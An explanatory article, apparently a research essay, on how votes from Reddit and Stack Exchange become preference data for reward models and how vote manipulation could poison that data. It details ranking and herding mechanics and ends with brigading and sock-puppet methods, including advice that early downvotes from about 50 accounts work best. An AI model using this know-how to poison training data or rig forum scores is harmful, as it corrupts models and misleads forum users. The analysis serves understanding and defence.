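# Vote manipulation as poisoning of preference data taken from online forums

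## How forum votes become training data

Vote manipulation is the use of fake, bought or organised votes to change the standing of posts and comments on an online forum. Developers have used forum votes to build some of the datasets that teach language models (the programs behind chatbots) what people like, so anyone who can manipulate the votes can also change the data. Changing training data to make a model behave as an attacker wants is called data poisoning.

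Most of these datasets come from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, of which the programmers' site Stack Overflow is the best known. On both, readers can upvote or downvote a post or reply, and its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Scores in Reddit data usually include an extra 1 for the author's own vote. A fake vote affects a chatbot only if it changes a score, the new score changes which of two comments a dataset marks as better, and enough of those marks change to affect what a model learns.

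### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model first learns to continue text by processing a great deal of it. It needs further training to give good answers, and nobody knows how to write down "a good answer" as a formula. Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, describes the usual workaround. Developers collect comparisons, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two replies, one of them labelled as preferred. The label is only relative, and Lambert points out that both replies may be wrong.

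Developers often pay annotators to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Forum threads provide the same kind of comparison at no cost. The question is the prompt, any two replies are the candidate responses, and the votes determine which one is labeled as preferred.

The pairs can then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number for how much people would like that reply. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the replies, and r for the reward model's number. The probability that people prefer y₁ is

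P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply)),

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is small when the model already gives the preferred reply a much higher number. It remains in everyday use: NVIDIA trained the 72-billion-parameter reward model of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) with this objective.

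Suppose a reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. If the dataset labels A the winner, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it labels B the winner, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A pair that contradicts the model's current scores here changes them almost three times as much as a pair that confirms them.

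The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device", whose judgements are underdetermined outside the range of its data. The loss also does not account for the vote margin, so a win by one vote and a win by a thousand yield the same label and count equally, unless whoever builds the dataset filters or weights the pairs.

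Preference pairs can influence the language model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model step by step towards replies that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N, a simpler method, they sample N replies to a prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and often train the language model on these winners. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the one above but replaces r(x,y) with β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the reply, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a small constant. Lowering this loss makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. A wrong label therefore affects the language model directly in DPO, whereas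 in best-of-N it must first change the reward model's ranking.

### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The best documented dataset of this kind is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built for training reward models. It has 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair consists of two top-level comments on a Reddit post that asks a question or gives an instruction. People wrote all the text, whereas other preference datasets often compare machine-written replies.

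The dataset's four creators chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people post questions, readers value replies for being helpful, and replies have to rest on something more objective than personal experience. Askengineers supplies 62,888 pairs and askculinary 50,367, but asksocialscience supplies only 3,041. Some pairs cover subjects where bad advice does harm, including 23,287 from legaladvice and 7,219 from askdocs, where people ask medical questions.

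Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit. The builders started with those 1,000, the highest-scoring of all time, and used Reddit's search to look for the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave them up to 7,500 distinct posts per subreddit. Popular posts and posts that resemble them are therefore more likely to be included in the sample.

A post had to date from before 2023, consist of text rather than a link, be unedited, contain no adult content, and have a score of at least 10. Each comment needed a score of at least 2. Since the score includes the commenter's own upvote, this means at least one more upvote than downvotes from other users. The builders excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question. They also took at most 50 comments per post, because a few huge threads would otherwise have dominated the data.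 Fifty comments can still form 1,225 pairs, though the other conditions reduce that number considerably.

SHP's most important condition is the timestamp rule, which keeps a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. Early comments tend to end with higher scores simply because more people see them, so if the older comment scores higher, one cannot tell whether readers liked it better or just saw it more. If the newer comment scores higher, it did so despite having had less time, so readers presumably did prefer it.

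For example, a thread might have three comments, posted at 9 a.m., 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., with scores of 40, 12 and 25 respectively. Comparing scores alone would give three pairs. The timestamp rule keeps only one, in which the 1 p.m. comment is preferred to the 10 a.m. one. The highest-scoring comment appears in no pair because it was posted first and no later comment outscored it.

The dataset card's list of selection criteria wrongly describes the preferred comment as "written no later than" the other. The card's introduction and field definitions give the opposite order. The time-difference field is defined as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the rejected one, and it is never negative. A sample record from the dataset's successor supports this definition. It comes from a question on the Stack Exchange site for academics about how to respond when an author asks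 whether you anonymously reviewed their paper. The preferred answer has a score of 5 and was posted 23,048 seconds, or about six and a half hours, after the other answer, which has a score of 2.

A model can learn from votes selected in this way. Stanford's SteamSHP-XL, a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on SHP and some of the AI company Anthropic's helpfulness data, picks the labelled winner in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The builders caution that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. They also say that the label is not what independent voters would have produced, because scores are public and later voters tend to follow them, an effect known as herding.

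The timestamp rule corrects for unequal exposure by comparing two posting times and two vote totals, but it does not detect manipulation. SHP does not record who voted or when, so a bought upvote looks the same as a sincere one in the dataset.

The same research group released a larger version, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), which adds Stack Exchange to Reddit and has 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas. *SHP-2* keeps the timestamp rule but lowers the score thresholds for Stack Exchange, where a question needs a score of only 5 and an answer can have any score except zero, including a negative one. The builders reason that stricter moderation on Stack Exchange gives the same quality at lower thresholds, and that a negative score there probably reflects a mistake more than abuse. *SHP-2* also drops the limit of 50 comments per post for Stack Exchange, because threads there are shorter.

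### Datasets that compare scores without using time

SHP is the careful case. Other builders have taken the higher score as the better reply and left posting times out of it.

Much of this work follows a method from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a training stage, "preference model pre-training", between learning to continue text and learning from a small set of careful human judgements. This stage used millions of pairs from public websites. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. They then sampled pairs of answers with different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.

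The logarithm makes the scale coarser at high vote counts than at low ones. Answers with five to ten upvotes all score 3 and so form no pairs, whereas a first upvote raises an answer's score from 0 to 1. The bonus for acceptance means that one user, the questioner, can outweigh several voters. For example, an accepted answer with five upvotes scores 4 and beats an unaccepted answer with ten.

Askell and colleagues used a cruder rule for Reddit. They paired comment threads that were identical except for the last comment and marked the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better, which produced 1.1 million training pairs. They used only a list of subreddits they considered good, and excluded deleted comments and comments by bots. A third source was Wikipedia, where they marked the text that editors had restored after suspected vandalism as better. About 70% of the combined dataset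 came from Stack Exchange.

After the extra stage of training on forum votes, a model needed fewer careful human judgements to reach a given accuracy, and the advantage was clearest when only about 500 judged pairs were available. This makes forum votes attractive to developers, but it also means that millions of votes have already shaped the model before it is trained on the small, expensive set of human judgements.

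*StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, similarly matches a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one. It contains tens of millions of pairs, with at most ten per question. The dataset is easy to use because torchtune, a library for adapting language models, has a ready-made loader for it, described in PyTorch's documentation for *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*.

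The largest well-described training run on votes is reported in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first gathered 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora, and trained a model on each set. On RewardBench, a common test for reward models, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. The team then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone, counting acceptance as an extra upvote. Two answers to the same question could form a pair if their scores differed at all.

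Wang and colleagues worried that small score gaps might be noise, so they trained separate models on pairs with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more. They concluded that the gap made no difference, though the model trained on the closest pairs did worst on RewardBench, with 79.9 against 84 to 86 for the others, and best on RM-Bench. These results gave them no strong reason to discard close pairs, which are common because most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes and many have none. A large part of such a dataset can therefore depend on a few votes per pair.

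*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that ignoring posting times makes the data worse, even without manipulation. Its dataset has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people post short stories in response to a suggested premise. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner had to lead by at least a quarter of its own count, so a story with 10 upvotes could lose only to one with 14 or more. The timestamp rule applied too. Because winners tended to be longer, Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

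They then trained the same small reward model on looser versions of the data. Without the timestamp rule, accuracy levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 pairs. With the rule but without the correction for length, it levelled off at 70% on 1.03 million pairs, and the model mostly preferred the longer story. The full set of filters did better than either with far fewer pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the timestamp rule because the test pairs had also passed it, and the looser versions differed in more than one respect. The results still suggest that a good share of what raw scores measure is exposure rather than taste.

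### Who uses vote-derived preferences now

LitBench has become the main source of Reddit votes for new research on reward models. Its best reward model agreed with the votes in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model that Fein and colleagues tested as a judge. They also had the reward model rank newly generated stories and asked 46 people in the United States and Britain to compare those it ranked highest and lowest. The readers' preferences agreed with the model's ranking, which is a good sign that it had learned something from the votes about stories and not only about Reddit.

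Others have since built on LitBench, sometimes indirectly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 LitBench pairs. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to relabel a further batch of stories, trained smaller judges on those labels, and used the smaller judges to train language models through online DPO, in which the language model keeps generating new pairs of replies for the judge to rank. The data in this last step contained no votes, although the judges' rankings derived from them. Raychev and colleagues call the original labels implicit preferences because no one on Reddit had been asked to compare the two stories.

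Forum votes also turn up in reward models meant for general use. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Tencent included LitBench's training pairs in a mixture of 60,000 pairs that also covered code, mathematics and safety. They also used LitBench as one of their seven tests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested on LitBench too, and its table of benchmarks lists the source of LitBench's labels as "Human upvote count", while it lists "Majority human voting" for several other benchmarks. If someone had manipulated the votes behind a test set, the test results would be less accurate, because a reward model could score lower for a correct judgment.

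The most sensitive recent use is in mental health. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to draft supportive replies, using comments from r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit for people in crisis. They first trained it to imitate 42,503 highly scored comments. For DPO, they paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15%, requiring a gap of at least 15 points. They also added pairs in which a human comment was preferred to one from their own model, for a total of 4,390 pairs. Their selection conditions cover scores but not posting times. Raters judged the resulting replies safer and more empathetic than the original Reddit comments, but the set of pairs is small and the replies are for people who may be suicidal.

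Among large developers, Alibaba has disclosed its use of forum votes most clearly. Wang and colleagues used their vote-trained model in the company's internal training pipeline as the starting point for a reward model, which they then trained further on in-house preferences. Compared with a reward model that lacked this starting point, it raised the language model's score on an internal writing test from 73.5 to 78.1 and on an internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5. The Qwen team also released a version, WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback, so other developers can use a model trained on 15 million vote comparisons without handling the votes themselves. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) includes it among the baselines as a state-of-the-art reward model.

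The companies with the strongest models do not appear to disclose whether they use forum votes. Anthropic's 2021 work shows that one of them had the method early, but it is not evidence about today's Claude models. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and the balance between human and AI-generated judgements in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also stresses that developers prefer comparisons between replies from the model they are training, or a close relative of it, and old forum comments cannot supply those. My guess is that votes play a minor part at these companies, if any.

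## Why early votes can decide the final score

The datasets described so far use the score a comment had when someone collected it, usually long after most of the voting was over. Early votes affect who sees a comment and what they think of it, so the votes in that score are not independent opinions, and a single early vote can raise or lower the final score by several votes.

Early votes influence later ones through ranking and herding. Forums rank high-scoring items near the top of the page, where more people see them and can vote on them. Herding occurs when people see that others liked a comment and become more likely to upvote it themselves. The difference matters for training data because SHP's timestamp rule is meant to correct for exposure but not for herding.

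### How Reddit ranked posts

Reddit used to publish its source code, and several programmers have copied or rewritten its ranking functions. The one for posts is called "hot". Write s for a post's score and t for the time of posting, in seconds since the start of 1970. Then

hot = sign(s) · log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + (t − 1,134,028,003) / 45,000,

where sign(s) is 1 for a positive score, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The long constant is just a moment in December 2005. This form appears in a copy of the code that Blender, the free 3D-graphics project, adapted for its own use, with its changes marked. The divisor, 45,000 seconds, is 12.5 hours. MIT ODL's *Sorting*, which documents a discussion site built on Reddit's code, spells out what that means: for every 12.5 hours that a post ages, it needs ten times the score to stay level with a newer one.

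The logarithm makes early votes more valuable than later ones. Going from a score of 1 to 10 adds one unit, and so does going from 10 to 100, so the first 10 points are worth as much as the next 90. A new post's first upvote from another user, which takes it from 1 to 2, helps its ranking as much as being posted about 3 hours and 46 minutes later would. The vote that takes a post from 100 to 101 is worth about 3 minutes.

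The constants look arbitrary, but *Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) derives a very similar formula, including the logarithm, from expected-utility theory.

An earlier version of the formula, which Coderwall quotes, multiplied the time term by the sign instead of the vote term. A post starts with a score of 1 from its author's own vote, so one downvote takes it to 0, where the sign is 0 and the formula gives 0. By 2013, a new post with a score of 1 would have had a value in the thousands. One early downvote could therefore put a post behind every post with a positive score until somebody upvoted it.

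The "hot" formula ranks posts, not comments, but it still affects preference data. SHP starts from the highest-scoring posts in each subreddit, and a post that nobody sees gets no comments or comment votes.

### How Reddit and Stack Exchange sort replies

Reddit once sorted comments by score alone. As *New “Best” comment sorting system*, an announcement on the forum Less Wrong, explains, this favours comments posted early, because people see those first. In 2009 Reddit introduced a sort called "best", based on the Wilson lower bound, a statistical formula from 1927. The idea is to rank a comment by a cautious estimate of the share of voters who like it. If p is the share of upvotes so far, n the number of votes, and z a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is, the bound is

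[p + z²/2n − z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

A comment with few votes gets a low estimate even if all of them are upvotes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe's explanation of Reddit's new sort, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. With the value of z in Reddit's code, their estimates (the lower bounds) are 0.74 and 0.59, so the comment with fewer votes ranks higher.

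With upvotes only, p is 1 and the formula shrinks to n/(n + z²). Descriptions of the sort often assume 95% confidence, for which z is 1.96, but the code uses lower, less cautious values. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) gives z as about 1.28, for an 80% interval. Blender's copy and an older one by amix (2013) use 1.0, so Reddit seems to have changed the setting at some point.

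| Upvotes, with no downvotes | Bound at 95% (z = 1.96) | Bound in the 2016 copy (z ≈ 1.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

In both columns, the first five votes raise the bound much more than the following 45.

Once a comment has many upvotes, a downvote changes its bound far more than another upvote does. In the 2016 version, a new comment with only its author's vote has a bound of 0.38. One more upvote raises it to 0.55 and one downvote lowers it to 0.16, so the two changes are roughly the same size. For a comment with 50 upvotes, another upvote raises the bound by only 0.0006, while a downvote lowers it by about 0.03, roughly fifty times as much. A downvote can therefore still move a comment near the top down the ranking.

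Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that the "best" sort doesn't stop early comments from staying at the top, as it was meant to. For a comment that 85% of voters like, the lower bound used for ranking needs about 25 votes to come close to its eventual value. A late comment starts low on the page, where few readers reach it, so it may never get those votes. The formula corrects for a small number of votes but not for the effect of a comment's position on how many votes it gets.

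When researchers ran the vote experiments described below, Reddit also showed only the first 200 comments of a thread by default. In a thread with thousands of comments, a small drop in rank could therefore hide a comment from anyone who did not load more comments.

Stack Overflow's 2009 post says that answers appear in descending order of score by default, and this was still the default across Stack Exchange when *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) studied it. The order makes no allowance for how new an answer is. Since most answers get few votes, one or two votes are often enough to change the order.

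### What position does to attention

People presumably look at the top of a page first, but measuring the effect takes some care because good posts are also more likely to be there. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, rotated ten posts so that each appeared at every rank. They showed 585 Reddit users in the United States screenshots of the posts in r/popular, a feed of active posts from across the site, and asked them to pick one to three to read. Some of the screenshots hid the vote and comment counts.

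Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%. Few participants said that position had influenced them, and they did not rate lower posts as less relevant, less trustworthy or of lower quality. Visible vote counts had no significant effect on which posts participants chose or how they rated them. The vote-count result may not hold elsewhere, because every post in the feed was already very popular and the counts did little to distinguish them. Participants were also choosing posts to read, not voting on comments.

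The formulas above describe how Reddit used to rank content. In 2017, Slashdot's *Reddit's Main Code Is No Longer Open Source* reported that the company was archiving its public code, partly because its internal version had already diverged from it. According to Social Media Today, Reddit has since told users of its mobile app that machine learning orders the posts in their home feed based on their own activity.

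Outsiders can still observe the results. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts. Recent comments and votes predicted which posts would climb and which would stay longer. When they matched posts with similar histories, those that moved up the feed then received more comments. The exact formula has changed, but rank and activity still reinforce each other, at least for posts. It is unclear how closely today's comment sort follows the 2016 code.

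### Herding without ranking

The best evidence for herding comes from an experiment on a site where votes did not affect the order of comments. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied an unnamed news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Between December 2010 and May 2011, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 got a downvote, and 95,290 got neither. Users later cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

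A fake initial upvote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive and raised the final score by 25% on average. The site listed comments by recency, so better placement cannot explain the difference. The mean score was 1.9, so the typical comment gained only about half a point. The effect on high scores was larger. Aral reports in *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that comments with the fake upvote were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more.

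Downvotes had no lasting effect on the average score because two reactions cancelled out. Readers who saw a downvoted comment were somewhat more likely to downvote it too, but they were even more likely to upvote it, apparently to correct a score they thought was unfair.

Fake upvotes seem to have changed some people's opinions, rather than just attracting more people who like to upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could examine this because they observed the same users many times. The share of upvotes rose within the same groups of users, and the team found little sign that the fake votes drew in a different sort of voter. The effect also varied by subject, and was strongest for politics, culture and society, and business.

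Aral concludes that deleting a fake review later does not undo the damage, because the real reviews it influenced are still there. The same is true of votes. If a platform cancels a fake upvote after a week, the score still includes any genuine votes it attracted in the meantime, and so does any dataset that copies the score.

### One random vote on Reddit

Both mechanisms operate on Reddit, where votes are visible and change the order of posts and comments. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, measured the joint effect by adding single random votes to the live site between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on Reddit and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Another program did the same with the newest comment on a post that was rising quickly. The vote came after a random delay of 0, 0.5,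 1, 5, 10, 30 or 60 minutes. Four days later, they recorded the final score and subtracted their own vote, so the differences below come entirely from other people's votes.

| | Given an upvote | Given a downvote | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 30,998 | 30,796 | 31,225 | 93,019 |
| Comments | 35,704 | 31,830 | 28,952 | 96,486 |

An upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. An upvoted post was also 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000, but a downvote didn't affect a post's chances of reaching that score.

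Comments showed almost the reverse pattern. A downvote cut their final score by 37.4% on average and made them 46.6% less likely to reach a very high score. An upvote had no clear effect on their average final score.

These averages are rough because most comments in the experiment never received a vote, while a few scored in the thousands and could shift the mean substantially. Glenski and Weninger therefore also used rank-based tests, which compare whole distributions and give less weight to extreme scores. By those tests, upvoted comments ended up significantly higher than untouched ones, and the shift was about as large as the downward shift from downvotes. An upvote does seem to help comments a little, although the effect doesn't show up in the mean.

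The finding on downvotes contradicts Muchnik and colleagues, who saw readers offset downvotes with upvotes. The difference is likely due to ranking. On a site that lists comments by date, a downvoted comment stays where it was, and sympathetic readers can still upvote it. On Reddit it moves down, and in a large thread it may drop out of the 200 visible comments, so those readers never see it. Glenski and Weninger suggest that this cut-off probably caused the large drop.

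Preference pairs consist of comments, for which the evidence of suppression is stronger than the evidence of promotion. An early downvote on comment A may therefore do more to put comment B ahead than an early upvote on B. The difference is probably smaller than the averages suggest, because a pair's label depends only on which comment is ahead, and the rank-based tests showed effects of similar size in both directions. The experiment also included replies to other comments and did not record their position in the thread, whereas SHP uses only top-level comments. The experiment did not cover Stack Exchange.

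Upvotes on posts matter too, since they help decide which threads a dataset like SHP includes.

### How early a vote has to be

Glenski and Weninger found that delaying a vote on a post made little difference to its effect. They had expected a vote after an hour to do less than a vote after 30 seconds, as it should if early votes matter because they start a chain reaction. The table shows the size of the shift at four of the seven delays, measured as the largest gap between the score distributions of treated and untouched items (0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap).

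| | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvoted posts | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| Downvoted posts | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Upvoted comments | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Downvoted comments | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.037 |

For posts, a vote cast an hour late worked almost as well as an immediate one. For comments, the effect of an upvote fell by two thirds and was no longer statistically significant at 60 minutes by the paper's standard. The effect of a downvote faded less than that of an upvote, and less steadily. A second test gave a significant result for downvotes at 60 minutes but not at 10 or 30, which looks more like noise than a real pattern.

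The common claim that the first few minutes decide everything is therefore too strong for posts but about right for upvotes on comments. The comment result makes sense because the program chose threads that were rising quickly, where an hour is long enough for many other votes to arrive and settle the order. In a slow thread, an hour may still count as early. The experiment did not include longer delays, so it does not show when a vote on a post stops mattering.

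### Which mechanism matters more

On most forums, the effect of an answer's position is hard to separate from the effect of its visible votes, because the top answer also has the most votes. Simply comparing early and late votes also can't show that one caused the other, because good answers get many of both even if no voter influences another.

Dev and colleagues addressed this problem on three Stack Exchange sites, covering English usage, mathematics and general computing. They used instrumental variables, a method economists developed for situations where an experiment is impossible. The method requires an outside factor that affects an answer's early votes or position but has no other connection with its later votes. Researchers first use that factor to predict early votes and position, then relate the later votes only to those predictions. This should separate the effect of early votes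 and position from that of the answer's quality.

Compared with this method, ordinary regression underestimated the effect of an answer's position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overestimated the effect of its visible early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The method's estimates depend on the outside factors being unconnected with later votes, which researchers can argue for but not test.

They also found that voters favour answers by people with gold badges, the site's rarest awards, and that ordinary regression understated this effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Badges and reputation come partly from votes on earlier answers, so votes on one answer can help that person's later answers.

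Other work also suggests that position has more influence than visible popularity. Dev and colleagues cite an experiment with paid online workers in which visible popularity had about half the influence of position or content. The Reddit feed experiment found a clear effect of rank but no effect of vote counts.

Reddit provides a partial test because, since 2013, it has let moderators hide comment scores for up to a day, which removes the number that readers might follow but leaves the ranking in place. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) compared 68 matched programming and data-science communities with hidden or visible scores. They expected hidden scores to reduce the attention that early comments get, but found little or no evidence of this. The study is weaker evidence than an experiment because moderators chose the setting themselves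 and the researchers examined patterns of discussion instead of final scores. Still, the result is what one would expect if early comments get attention mainly because of their ranking.

Muchnik and colleagues showed that herding occurs on a site where nothing else could explain the effect. On Reddit and Stack Exchange, however, ranking is probably the larger part of the problem.

### What the timestamp rule corrects

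A comment's final score is roughly V × q, where V is the number of people who see it and q is the average net vote per person. A dataset builder wants to know which of two comments has the higher q but can see only the scores. If V depended only on time since posting, the timestamp rule would solve the problem, because a later comment could outscore an earlier one only by having a higher q.

This reasoning fails when a forum ranks comments, because a later comment can have more viewers. Suppose comment A appears at 9 a.m. and its first reader downvotes it. It drops down the page, 500 people see it, and it gains 0.04 points per viewer, for a score of 20. Comment B appears at 10 a.m., gets a few quick upvotes and stays near the top. It has 3,000 viewers and gains only 0.01 points per viewer, for a score of 30. The rule accepts this pair and labels B as preferred, although A gained four times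 as many points per viewer.

The rule removes the advantage of having been posted longer, and the LitBench results suggest that this helps. But that extra time may account for only a small part of the difference in exposure. In the 2022–23 data on r/popular, posts stayed in the top 100 for an average of 6.1 hours. If most of a thread's readers arrive during a period like this, two comments posted before it are available to those readers for nearly the same time, and the comments' positions when the readers arrive matter far more than which was posted first.

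The rule also doesn't remove the effect of herding. If B's first votes persuade later readers to upvote it, its q rises as well as its V, and comparing posting times cannot reveal that. Nor can it reveal the advantage of gold badges on Stack Exchange, a source of data for SHP-2. Datasets that ignore posting times, such as StackExchange Paired, contain these biases as well as the original bias from posting time.

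Glenski and others tested how well Reddit scores match what people prefer when nobody influences them, in a study described by Dev and colleagues. They used an internet game, GuessTheKarma, to collect independent judgements on 400 pairs of images from Reddit. Players saw no scores or ranking, and Reddit's scores predicted their choices poorly. The result does not carry over directly to SHP, because preferences between images may be harder to predict than preferences between answers to questions, and the image pairs had not passed a timestamp rule.

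If luck in the early votes has nothing to do with what a comment says, it adds wrong labels at random, and a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs can still learn what readers tend to like. But if someone always uses early votes to favour the same product or opinion, the wrong labels are consistent with one another, and the model can learn that person's preference too.

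## How votes are manipulated and what it costs

Someone who wants to bias a score has to bring the thread votes it would not otherwise have received. They can persuade real people to vote, run many accounts themselves, or pay someone who runs such accounts.

### Raids by real users

Brigading is organised voting by people who come to a thread together to change its scores. The organiser only has to post a link to the thread in another community whose members care enough to follow it and vote. The accounts belong to real people with ordinary histories, so no single vote looks suspicious. The telltale sign is a burst of votes soon after the link appears, from people who have never taken part in the thread's community before. The main weakness of brigading is that the organiser has little control over how many people come or how they vote, and the crowd soon moves on.

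Reddit does not publish who cast which vote, so outsiders who study raids count comments instead. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) used 1.8 billion Reddit comments from January 2014 to April 2017 to study the effects of 137,113 links from posts in one subreddit to threads in another. They compared the linked threads with unlinked ones posted in the same subreddit at nearly the same time. In the 12 hours after the link, comments by members of the linking subreddit rose 8.8-fold in the linked threads and 1.6-fold in the unlinked ones. They called a link a "mobilization" if these comments rose more than 1.6-fold in the linked thread, which happened in 22,075 cases, or about 16%.

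They then used a text classifier, which was right about 80% of the time, to judge whether the linking post was hostile. That left 1,809 hostile mobilizations. In one example, a post on r/conspiracy called the commenters in an r/Documentaries thread "brainwashed idiots" for their views on the 9/11 attacks, and several r/conspiracy members left angry comments there. Moderators removed about 20% of the comments in threads targeted by a hostile mobilization, compared with 0.8% in the matched threads.

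Fewer than 1% of the linking communities started 74% of the hostile raids, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. The people who posted the links were more active in their own subreddit than comparable members, but those who followed the links were less active. Raids tended to target communities that discussed similar subjects from a different point of view.

These figures count comments, and many people who follow a link may vote without commenting, so the number of raids that changed scores could be much higher or lower. The findings still matter for preference data because SHP consists largely of advice forums, which are probably frequent targets of raids. Kumar and colleagues noticed that advice communities, along with controversial ones, produced many hostile links, and raids usually connect similar communities.

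Friendly mobilizations were also about eleven times as common as hostile ones. A friendly link brings in people whose tastes may differ from the regular readers', and their votes can change which answer wins even if nobody means to manipulate the outcome.

A dataset builder could exclude threads that the worst offenders had linked to, but would need to update the list of offenders regularly because the focus of conflict shifts over time. Datta and Adar (2018) found this shift in *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* by mapping conflicts from how subreddits reward and sanction individual users.

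### Many accounts under one person's control

Sock puppets are accounts that one person or group secretly runs while pretending they belong to different people. The owner controls how they all vote, so the owner doesn't have to rely on other people's enthusiasm. But each account can vote only once on a given comment, so the owner needs a separate account for each vote, and accounts made in bulk tend to resemble one another.

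The best known field test on Reddit comes from the consulting firm Thinkst, whose researchers wanted to know how easily fake accounts could influence what people read. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, paid for the work. *Weapons of Mass Distraction* (Desai, Slaviero and Meer, 2014) describes how they used about 50 accounts in two subreddits. The computer security forum r/netsec had over 130,000 subscribers according to Vice, while r/worldnews had more than six million.

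In the security forum, they could easily upvote a new post onto the front page. In r/worldnews, 50 upvotes were not enough to do this reliably, so they also downvoted competing posts. Downvotes worked better there, and lowered one post from 70 points to 30. They advised downvoting as early as possible, because a post that drops out of sight stops attracting genuine upvotes.

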